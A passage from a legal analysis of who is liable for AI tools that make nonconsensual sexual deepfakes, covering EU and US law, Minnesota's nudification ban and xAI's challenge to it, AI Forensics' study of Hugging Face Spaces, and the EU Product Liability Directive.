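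A general image model is almost certainly lawful content under this definition. It breaks no law in itself, and a reading that covered every file with a possible unlawful use would also cover photo-editing software. An adapter for nudity is probably lawful too, if its page doesn't mention real people. F has a better case against an adapter trained on her face and displayed with sexual samples, because the samples may be illegal even if the weights are not. She could also compare a page offering a tool for undressing real people to an advertisement for a banned product. That comparison became stronger on 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban on AI for sexual deepfakes took effect (Euronews, *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur*, 2026). Before the EU adopted the ban, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that existing laws, starting with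 the DSA, already secured a degree of compliance (Agence Europe, *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*). Those laws cover the pictures, but whether they also cover the tools depends on this unsettled definition.

Removing a file may not keep it off the site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users copied adapters from Civitai to Hugging Face after Civitai decided to ban them. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to block identical copies of illegal material, as well as near-copies the host can recognise without a fresh assessment. Software can spot an identical adapter file immediately. But if someone trains the adapter for one more step, all its fingerprints change, and the host would have to work out what the new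 file does.

Data protection law may give F a claim that the exemption does not block. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian website falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The Court of Justice held that the site's operator was jointly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, had to check before publication whether such sensitive advertisements came from the person they described, and could not use the older version of the hosting exemption to escape those duties. The ruling concerned an online marketplace, but F could argue that an adapter's page with her name and sexual samples is similar. If a court agreed, C would have to check such pages before publishing them.

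### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores files and also offers *Spaces*, small demonstration apps that users write and anyone can run in a browser, often free and on Hugging Face's own computers. In July 2026 it had 1.5 million Spaces and 2.9 million stored models. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report published that month by the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes three separate tests of Spaces.

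| Subject | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The top nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked most relevant on 25 June | One six-word prompt asking each model to make the person in an AI-generated picture topless | Seven complied |
| Safeguards | The most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each, limited to those that output images or video | A language model read the code of each Space | 3% checked the output; none checked prompts or uploaded pictures |
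| Demand | 1,081 different requests sent in one week to image-editing Spaces that AI Forensics had set up | The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error; another model classified the requests | 73% were sexual |

News reports tended to merge the first two tests. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer des*, calls the nine models the most-used editing tools, although the researchers chose them by Hugging Face's relevance ranking. The 3% figure comes from a different, larger sample. A US senator's letter puts that sample at nearly 500 Spaces, so about 15 had a filter. The code review could also miss some safeguards, because a Space that sends its requests to an outside service that refuses to make nudes may have no filter in its own code. The test of the nine models suggests that such refusals are uncommon among popular image editors.

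Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. The classifier labelled 6.7%, about 53 requests, as targeting a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests to the Spaces.

Bouchaud and Semenzin are too confident in calling the 73% a lower bound on the grounds that they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. To protect users' privacy, they recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests. Since every attempt failed, a determined user may have reworded the same request many times, while somebody who wanted to remove a background probably went elsewhere. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. The test is good evidence that many people try to use ordinary-looking Spaces to make fake nudes, but it doesn't reliably show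 what share of Hugging Face's users do so.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The company did not at first answer questions from the magazine WIRED, though some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after WIRED contacted it. Senator Maggie Hassan's letter of 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites two later statements in which Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted, said it was working on the problem, and said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the technical obstacles were and requested answers by 20 August.

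AI Forensics had recommended such central filters, according to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026). In August it published a partial answer to the company. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) report that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other software operate an app automatically. They built a system that sends a Space a picture and checks whether the result shows the same face on a sexualised body, and they used it to find several Spaces that could undress people. They say it misses some sexualised pictures of clothed people, and celebrity fakes made without an uploaded photograph.

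This shows that Hugging Face could test most popular image editors, which is a different task from filtering every request. A failed test would need interpreting, because seven of the nine models in the first study would have failed, and most of them presumably have plenty of lawful uses. Hugging Face could sensibly require a filter on any Space that fails and remove those that advertise undressing.

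Spaces differ legally from stored weights because they run on the host's computers and the host can switch them off. This makes C look more like D. C would still have a fair argument under Section 230 that it contributed only computing power, since the Space's author wrote the code, A supplied the model and E asked for the picture. F would answer that C's own computers generated the fake nude. On the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics accuses Hugging Face of helping people compare and improve such tools, but the report attributes the comparisons to text that users wrote, which Section 230 covers squarely. The report disclaims any legal conclusion.

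The stored files raise the older problem of removal after notice. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage* reported that adapters of real people were still up more than a week after 404 Media exposed them. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the site had since removed some or all of the content from most of the accounts Transformer had identified, but most of the accounts remained. A US court would probably treat such delays as protected publishing decisions. In Europe, a host that delayed could lose its exemption from liability for any clearly illegal file.

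Loupia reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos, and Arcom, the media regulator that enforces the DSA in France. A referral is only a request to look into the matter. The regulators could ask whether Hugging Face handles notices properly. A list of Spaces that undress people would give the company specific knowledge that a general report does not. Ordering a filter on every prompt would be harder, because the DSA forbids imposing a general duty to monitor.

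## What do US laws on sexual deepfakes demand of toolmakers, and are they constitutional?

Negligence, accomplice liability and Section 230 all predate modern image generators, and they rarely give F a dependable claim against A. American legislators have since written laws specifically about sexual deepfakes. Most of these punish people who share a picture or require platforms to remove it. A few states have also made suppliers of the tools liable, and Minnesota's law is the broadest of these. In October 2026 a federal appeals court stopped the state from enforcing it, at least against xAI, while the company argues that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

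The laws differ a good deal in what a defendant has to know:

| Law | Target | Required state of mind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal), crimes | People who publish intimate pictures or threaten to | Knowing publication; for adults, also intent to harm or actual harm | Up to two years in prison for publishing pictures of adults, three for minors |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties | Sites and apps that carry users' content | None, once a valid request arrives | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |
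| DEFIANCE Act (federal bill) | People who share sexual deepfakes, or make them to share | Knowledge of the act, and at least recklessness about consent | Victims' suits for $150,000 or more |
| California's AB 621 | Makers and sharers, nudification services, and companies that help them | Knowledge or recklessness, which a court may presume | Suits by victims and public prosecutors |
| Tennessee's 2025 law | People who make, distribute or possess software designed for AI-generated CSAM | Knowledge | Criminal prosecution |
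| Arkansas's 2025 law | Developers of image generators | None, but the developer must have lacked "reasonable safeguards" | Suit by the state |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Anyone who owns or controls a tool that people can use to nudify | None | Victims' suits, and penalties of up to $500,000 for each access, download or use |

### Removing the picture but not the tool

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it created new crimes and, separately, a set of platform duties that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

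The crimes concern publishing an intimate picture online or threatening to do so. Suppose E posts a fake nude of F, an adult. A prosecutor has to show that F did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the picture shows, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that E either meant to harm her or did. If F is a minor, it is enough that E wanted to humiliate or harass her, or to arouse someone, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). E does not commit these crimes by making the picture and keeping it. A and B don't commit them by publishing weights, because the Act covers pictures.

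The other duties apply to a *covered platform*, which the Act mainly defines as a site or app that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content" (Nelson Mullins, 2025). The Act also covers sites that regularly publish NCII as part of their business. To request removal, a victim has to identify the picture, state in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find known copies (National Law Review).

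C is almost certainly a covered platform if it has a gallery of users' pictures, as Civitai does. A site that mainly stores model files is less clearly covered, although users upload those files too. F could make C delete the fake nudes on B's download page within two days. She couldn't use the Act to make C delete B's adapter, because the duty covers "visual depictions" and an adapter isn't one. Anyone who had the adapter could still make similar pictures after C removed the originals.

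The platform duties began on 19 May 2026. Shortly before then, the FTC sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and TikTok, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. It then warned 12 nudification services that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for victims to request removal, though it said this was not a formal finding.

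D could therefore fix the fault the FTC identified by adding a removal form and answering requests, while continuing to undress people in photographs. D might also deny being a covered platform. If D sends each picture only to the customer who asked for it, its app is hardly a forum, and the FTC would have to argue that D regularly makes NCII available as part of its business.

The law professor Jess Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the statute "a weapon of mass censorship". The removal rules do give platforms a reason to delete too much. They protect a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, and they have no counter-notice procedure like the one for copyright. A platform has 48 hours to judge a claim about consent that it usually can't check. A model host, however, would mainly lose some sample pictures, because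 the Act doesn't apply to the models themselves.

### State laws that reach suppliers

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a federal right to sue people who knowingly shared a sexual deepfake of them, made it in order to share it, or asked for it and received it. The defendant must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the House passes it too. The bill would have little effect on A, which neither makes nor shares the picture, but it might apply to D, whose servers make the picture and send it to E.

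California went further with AB 621, which took effect in January 2026 and extends liability for deepfake pornography to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids it. If a service exists primarily to make such material, courts will presume its operator knew that the person depicted had not consented, unless the operator shows that the person did. Companies that keep the service running also face a presumption against them if they continue for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does.

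D's app is the kind of service the California legislature had in mind. C could be liable if D runs the app on C's computers and C ignores the evidence. A is much safer because its model has other purposes and it has no ongoing relationship with D to end.

Tennessee's 2025 law makes it a felony to knowingly produce, distribute or possess software specifically designed to make AI-generated CSAM. A general image model is not specifically designed for that, and neither is an adapter for adult nudity. But an adapter that B trained to make sexual images of children would fit the description closely. A prosecutor would not have to connect the adapter to a user's crime, as they would in a case based on accomplice liability.

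Unlike Tennessee's law, the Arkansas law on "reasonable safeguards" could apply to A's general model. Like negligence law, it raises the problem of deciding what is reasonable for a model that anyone can retrain.

### What Minnesota's law prohibits

Minnesota's governor signed House File 1606 (HF 1606) in May 2026, after only one legislator voted against it. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the law as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology that makes that conduct possible.

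The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service from letting a user "access, download, or use" it to *nudify* a picture or video. They also may not nudify one for a user. Nobody may advertise or promote such a tool, even if somebody else owns it.

Nudifying a picture means altering or generating it to show an intimate part that isn't visible in an original picture of an identifiable individual. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that individual. Another Minnesota statute defines intimate parts to include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, as well as the genital area. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act is narrower, covering genitals, the pubic area, the anus, female nipples and sexually explicit conduct. A fake picture of F in a bikini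 would usually fall outside the federal Act but could well break Minnesota's law.

HF 1606 makes no exception for consent. If a woman uses an app to undress a photograph of herself, the app's provider breaks the law just as it does when someone else uploads the photograph. The state also doesn't have to prove that the provider knew what the user was doing, intended it, or was careless in failing to stop it.

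The statute exempts tools that require a user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement in controlling the output. The exemption is meant to protect ordinary image-editing software, in which a person does most of the work by hand.

The person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual losses, including mental suffering, and for punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can also seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If 200 people in Minnesota downloaded A's model to make fake nudes, and a court counted each download as a violation, the maximum civil penalty would be $100 million.

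Section 1201, the copyright ban on tools that break digital locks, applies to tools based on their design, other uses or marketing. HF 1606 has no such limits, so a program with thousands of lawful uses can violate it if an unskilled user can also use the program to nudify a picture.

### Can a publisher of weights comply?

The word "download" suggests that legislators were thinking of software that people run on their own computers as well as online services. Whether the law covers A is still uncertain.

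A could argue that it does not "allow" anyone to nudify pictures, because its licence forbids doing so. That reading would also protect xAI, whose terms prohibit nudifying real people, and Minnesota has not proposed that reading in court. A has a better argument about copies that people downloaded before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, because it is hard to say that a company allows something it has no power to prevent.

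The exemption for technical skill may also help A. Users must install software to run A's bare weights, and may have to experiment with adapters and settings to make a convincing fake. But the exemption refers to skill in controlling the *output*, so the hours E spends getting the software to work may not count. The exemption also becomes harder to rely on as other people build simpler tools. A's model may no longer require skill a few months after its release if B has released an adapter and somebody else has put both files into a one-click program.

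The definition is also hard to apply to some text-to-image models because it refers to an "original unaltered" picture. E may type F's name into a model with an adapter for F's face, without uploading a photograph. A court would then have to decide whether the pictures B used to train the adapter count as originals.

D can comply by switching off the feature for customers in Minnesota. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI did this. A can block Minnesota visitors from its own download page, but this does little good when other sites have copies. Somebody in Wisconsin can also download the model lawfully and take it to Minneapolis on a laptop. A's only reliable way to comply is not to release a model anywhere if an unskilled person could use it to nudify pictures. Minnesota would then be setting the rule for open models in every other state.

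A could object that one state may not regulate trade in the rest of the country, but this argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. A might do better by contesting jurisdiction. HF 1606 lets a Minnesota court hear a case whenever the victim lives in the state, but the US Constitution also requires the defendant to have enough contact with the state, and A may have done nothing there except make a file available online.

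B faces more legal risk than A if its adapter mainly makes it easier to undress people in images. B owns the adapter, controls its page, and may break the advertising rule by describing what the adapter does. The law makes no exception for hobbyists, so B could in theory owe $500,000 for a single download of a free file.

C controls a website where people download such files, but it has a good defence for files its users upload, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws and HF 1606 expressly leaves Section 230 intact. D, which runs the model and sends customers the results, has the weakest defence of the four.

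### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Two days later it asked for an emergency order. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reasoned that the harm could hardly be immediate if xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. The law came into force the next day.

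xAI then sought a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the lawsuit. In August the federal government filed a statement comparing HF 1606 with federal laws, while Minnesota asked Judge Frank to dismiss the case, according to Mealey's' *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026).

On 4 September Judge Frank refused the injunction. A company seeking one normally has to show that it will otherwise suffer *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that money can't put right later, and he thought xAI's delay suggested that it would not. He also found that the public interest favoured the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota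 Nudification Law, War Rages on* quotes him calling the constitutional issues "complex" and promising to give them "full consideration" when he rules on the state's motion to dismiss.

xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted an injunction for the duration of the appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges usually consider a party's chances of winning before they grant such an order, so the Eighth Circuit probably thinks xAI has a serious case. But nobody outside the court knows which argument persuaded it.

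In February, the same court had refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. That refusal makes the order for xAI more striking, though xAI's delay was much shorter and the court evidently didn't think it was reason enough to deny the request.

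Other companies should be cautious about relying on news reports that describe the law as blocked, such as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI asked Judge Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI, and since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) federal courts have had less freedom to protect people who are not part of a lawsuit. xAI also sued only the attorney general, so victims may still be able to bring their own claims against other companies.

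Kosseff (2026) suggests in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind the Constitution requires before an AI company can be held liable, which could matter well beyond Minnesota.

### Does the law forbid too many lawful pictures?

xAI argues that HF 1606 is *overbroad*. Under this doctrine, a court can strike down a whole statute if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately restrict. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court stressed that the challenger has to examine the full range of a law's applications, and a few troubling examples are not enough.

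xAI's examples include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a satirical picture of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. It also points out that HF 1606 covers pictures to which the subject consented, and has no exception for art, medicine, education or journalism.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied in August in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It did not deny that the law applies to swimwear pictures. It argued that a competitive swimmer chooses to be seen in a speedo, while somebody photographed in ordinary clothes does not. That distinction explains why an unwanted swimwear picture can be degrading, but not why the state should prohibit one that the subject asked for.

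On consent, the state argued that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. This is true of many private pictures but not of all lawful uses. For example, a woman planning reconstructive surgery might want a realistic picture of the likely result, which can't be photographed before the operation.

The state also argues that the law exempts satire because nobody would take a satirical picture for fact. But the statute's test is only whether a reasonable person would believe that the *intimate part* belongs to the person shown. Viewers may know that Pritzker never wrestled Christie and still think that the bare chest in the picture looks like his own. The sumo picture might be lawful on other grounds, but the statute's wording does not support an exemption as broad as the state claims.

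An older Minnesota law shows how legislators can restrict intimate images constitutionally. The law made sharing private sexual images without consent a crime, and Minnesota's supreme court upheld it in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the court applied *strict scrutiny*, which requires a law to serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means. The law passed this test because it covered a narrow category of harmful material and had clear exemptions.

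The court in *Casillas* refused to create a new category of unprotected speech. It upheld an older NCII law because of limits that HF 1606 mostly lacks. The state still cites the case in support of HF 1606, claiming that NCII has no constitutional protection at all.

Minnesota has a stronger argument when it emphasises what people do with these tools. xAI reported more than 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026, but gave no comparable figures for the lawful pictures that HF 1606 would prevent. Without those figures, xAI could lose an overbreadth challenge.

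The state also somewhat overstates the law on pictures of minors. It argues that the First Amendment does not protect AI-generated pornography of children, citing a 1982 case about photographs of real abuse. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man had made a picture by putting a girl's face on an adult's body. The Eighth Circuit thought such a picture might have some protection because nobody had abused a child to make it, but upheld his conviction because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the girl. That reasoning would help F if E had made a fake of her as a minor, but it supports a law about children more than a law about everybody.

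### Liability without knowledge

The law's lack of a knowledge requirement may be a greater weakness than its breadth. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a Los Angeles bookseller was sentenced to jail for keeping an obscene book in his shop, under a city ordinance that did not require proof that he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down even though the Constitution does not protect obscenity. It reasoned that a bookseller liable for books he hadn't read would stock only those he had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful books.

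A similar problem arises for image tools. Suppose users in Minnesota ask a hosted editor to undress people 10,000 times a year, and it blocks 99.9% of those requests. The ten that succeed could cost the company up to $5 million. Its safest response is to block anything that might lead to a violation, including swimwear advertisements and anatomical drawings based on photographs. Kosseff also noted in July, in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), that a company could be liable even if it tried to prevent the misuse.

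A is in a worse position than Smith, who could have read his stock, because A can't inspect pictures that strangers will later make on their own computers.

Minnesota probably couldn't distinguish *Smith* by arguing that Smith faced jail while HF 1606 carries only civil penalties. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court relied partly on *Smith* when it limited civil damages for libel, because fear of a large award can silence people as effectively as fear of prosecution. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), it required states to prove at least recklessness before punishing threats, so that people would not avoid lawful speech for fear that it would be taken as a threat.

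In court, the state mostly answered that xAI knew about the abuse. It argued that a company that can count tens of thousands of violations cannot "play the proverbial ostrich". This is a good reason to hold xAI liable under a law that requires knowledge, but a poor defence of a law that doesn't. It also doesn't justify applying such a law to a weights publisher that has no way to count violations.

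A stronger argument for the state is that strict liability is normal for dangerous products. If a court regards an image generator as a product with a harmful feature, it may consider *Smith* irrelevant. But product liability requires a defect, whereas HF 1606 makes a company with the best available safeguards as liable as one with none.

### Is supplying a tool conduct or speech?

Minnesota's main argument is that the First Amendment barely applies. It says xAI isn't speaking, because xAI supplies a tool and its users make the pictures. The state adds that xAI can't sue on behalf of users who want to nudify people, because xAI's own policy forbids this.

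If the law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, a court would apply *intermediate scrutiny*. The law must then promote a substantial government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The state has serious evidence of harm. Three women told legislators that a man they trusted had made sexual fakes of them and dozens of others. One of the three lost two months of work and went into debt while helping to identify the other victims. The state argues that laws against sharing pictures come too late, because F is harmed as soon as the model makes the picture, whether or not E shows it to anyone.

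The state also relies on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court upheld section 1201's limits on selling tools that break digital locks. The judges compared selling these tools to selling lock picks for burgling bookshops. Lock picks may help somebody get a book, but selling them has little to do with the expressive act of reading it.

This comparison gives Minnesota limited help. A lock pick works the same way whatever is behind the door, but whether a tool is illegal under HF 1606 depends on what its pictures show. That usually makes a restriction *content-based* and subject to strict scrutiny. Minnesota responds that it is targeting harm and isn't trying to suppress an idea. Courts have accepted similar arguments for rules about nude dancing, but those rules mostly limited where and how people could perform, while HF 1606 bans the tool altogether unless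 it takes skill to use.

Kosseff points out that the First Amendment may protect the company and the people who receive the picture, as well as the person who writes the prompt, and that courts have yet to decide how these interests relate to one another. In *Garcia*, the Florida case about a chatbot, the judge was not prepared at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

A might be a better challenger than xAI. If A's licence permits consensual nudity, its interests are closer to those of the lawful users it would be defending. A could also undermine the state's claim that HF 1606 is narrow, because a ban on one feature could amount to a ban on publishing A's model. Minnesota stresses that xAI can switch off nudification and leave the rest of Grok running. A can't switch it off in weights people already have, and the evidence on filtering and unlearning suggests that A can't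 reliably remove it before release either.

### Are weights speech?

American courts have not decided whether publishing model weights is speech, but they have considered other kinds of computer files. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal appeals court held that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected as speech.

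This reasoning applies poorly to model weights. A programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how his method works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. A could reply that researchers study weights and learn from one another's models. A release is therefore part of a scientific exchange for some recipients, though hardly for E.

In *Universal v. Corley*, a case about the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS, the judges accepted that the program was speech but still upheld the order against publishing it. Code can both inform a reader and make a computer do something without anybody understanding it. The judges held that section 1201 was aimed only at what DeCSS did, so they applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that approach, A might gain very little by persuading a court that its weights are partly speech, because E wants the file for what it does.

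A recent ruling on files for printing guns points in the same direction. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged New Jersey's restrictions on who may receive them. In 2026 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the state. Minnesota's lawyers summarise the decision as holding that the code was not expressive. If that reasoning applies to model weights, a developer can't rely on the general argument that code is speech, and would have to show what its own file communicates and to whom.

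DeCSS unlocks a disc and a gun file produces a gun, but an image model produces pictures, most of which the First Amendment protects. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Ink is not speech, but the tax singled out the press and gave the state a way to pressure it. xAI cites the case, and Minnesota replies that the company challenging the tax was a newspaper with its own speech to protect. That reply has some force, but the case still suggests that A may not need to prove that weights are speech if it can show that a law would stop people from making many lawful pictures.

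This argument is much stronger for a general model than for a specialised one. An adapter made only for sexual images of children has almost no lawful output to protect, so Tennessee's law should be easier to defend than Minnesota's, though it is still open to challenge. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the government could not ban realistic sexual images of children if no real child was involved and the images were not obscene. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for privately possessing obscene images of children that he had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on an old ruling that protects the possession of obscene material at home, and prosecutors appealed. Someone who kept an illegal adapter on a home computer might try the same argument against Tennessee's ban on possession, but it would not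 protect B for sharing one.

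## How does European Union law treat suppliers of open models?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, a question on which American courts still disagree. It makes manufacturers pay for certain injuries from defective software even if nobody was careless. The EU has also amended the AI Act, its main statute on artificial intelligence, to ban many systems that make sexual deepfakes or CSAM. Unlike Minnesota's law, the ban exempts general-purpose systems with adequate safeguards. Both EU laws treat a company's free release quite differently from a hobbyist's.

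### Software becomes a product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until the same day to write the rules into national law, according to IBF Solutions' *The new EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853*. A directive from 1985 still governs older products, including Stable Diffusion 1.x, and lawyers never agreed whether it covered downloaded software. If F's country misses the deadline, she generally can't enforce the new directive against a private company until her country passes its own law, because a directive binds governments.

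The preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, treats software as a product whether people store it on a device or reach it online, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes information and "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. If A argued that a file of numbers is only information, the argument would be as weak as it is in American law. The Directive also covers intangible components, so the weights inside D's app would be covered even if a court doubted that the file alone was a product.

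### When is a free model commercial?

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository is not commercial in itself, but charging for it is. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

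A company can also act commercially when it gives something away. If A sells a hosted version of its model and the free weights bring in customers, a court would probably treat the release as part of A's business. A university laboratory has a much better claim to the exclusion, and the preamble's default position is that non-profit organisations do not supply open-source software commercially.

A may also fail the test's other requirement, that the software be open source. The preamble describes open-source software as software with openly shared source code that anyone may run, change and redistribute. Many open-weight models have licences that restrict commercial use, and their developers often keep the training code private. The exclusion may not cover such a model, even if the company calls it "open source".

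### What F would have to prove

F has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so F can claim if she develops depression that a doctor diagnoses. Humiliation or loss of privacy alone isn't enough. Even so, she is better off than under American negligence law, which often doesn't compensate purely emotional harm.

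A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, including some misuse, but the preamble's examples of misuse are fairly innocent, such as a machine operator who loses concentration. A would object that making a fake nude is nothing like these examples. F's better argument is that the law now requires safeguards against exactly this misuse.

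She would also get help with evidence. Once F has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order A to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. That could include A's records of how it filtered its training data and what its testers found. The court must presume that the model was defective if:

- A fails to disclose the evidence
- the model breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm F suffered
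- the harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, which is unlikely here because the model did what E asked.

If the model is defective and F's injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, F only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

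In the earlier example, where a filter would have prevented 30% of misuse, F would lose in many American courts. Under the Directive, however, she could argue that a sexual fake is the typical result of leaving out such a filter, and A would have to show that E would have made the picture anyway. A might still succeed, since 70% of abusers in the example would get past the filter.

A couldn't avoid liability by blaming E, because a manufacturer stays fully liable to the victim when a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage. A couldn't avoid liability through a disclaimer in its licence either.

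Publishing weights gives A one advantage over a company that hosts its model. Courts normally judge a product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control. A hosted model never fully leaves its operator's control, so the operator may be liable for failing to update it. A can publish an improved version but can't install it on E's computer, and the Directive doesn't make manufacturers liable when owners choose not to install updates.

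### Modified models and finished apps

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer too. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard.

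Retraining a general image model to undress people clearly increases a hazard. But if A was careful, it will have foreseen such retraining in its risk assessment, and B could then argue that the modification was not "substantial". If that argument succeeded, A would be worse off for having been careful. A court could avoid this result by distinguishing between misuse that A warned about and changes that A planned for.

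D can't shift liability to A because it got the model for free. A company that builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, while the people who wrote it are not. If A released the model commercially, F could also sue A as the maker of a defective component. A would have a defence if the defect came from the design of D's app.

### What national law has to cover

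In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and sometimes presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI produced. These rules might have helped F where the Product Liability Directive doesn't, for example if she has no diagnosed illness or if the developer isn't commercial.

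F must now rely on national law for such claims. German law, for example, allows fault-based claims alongside strict product liability. F could seek compensation for a serious violation of her right of personality, which protects people's dignity and control over their image. She could also sue someone who intentionally or negligently breaks a statute meant to protect people like her. The AI Act's new ban may count as such a statute, although no court has decided this.

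### The AI Act's exemption for open source

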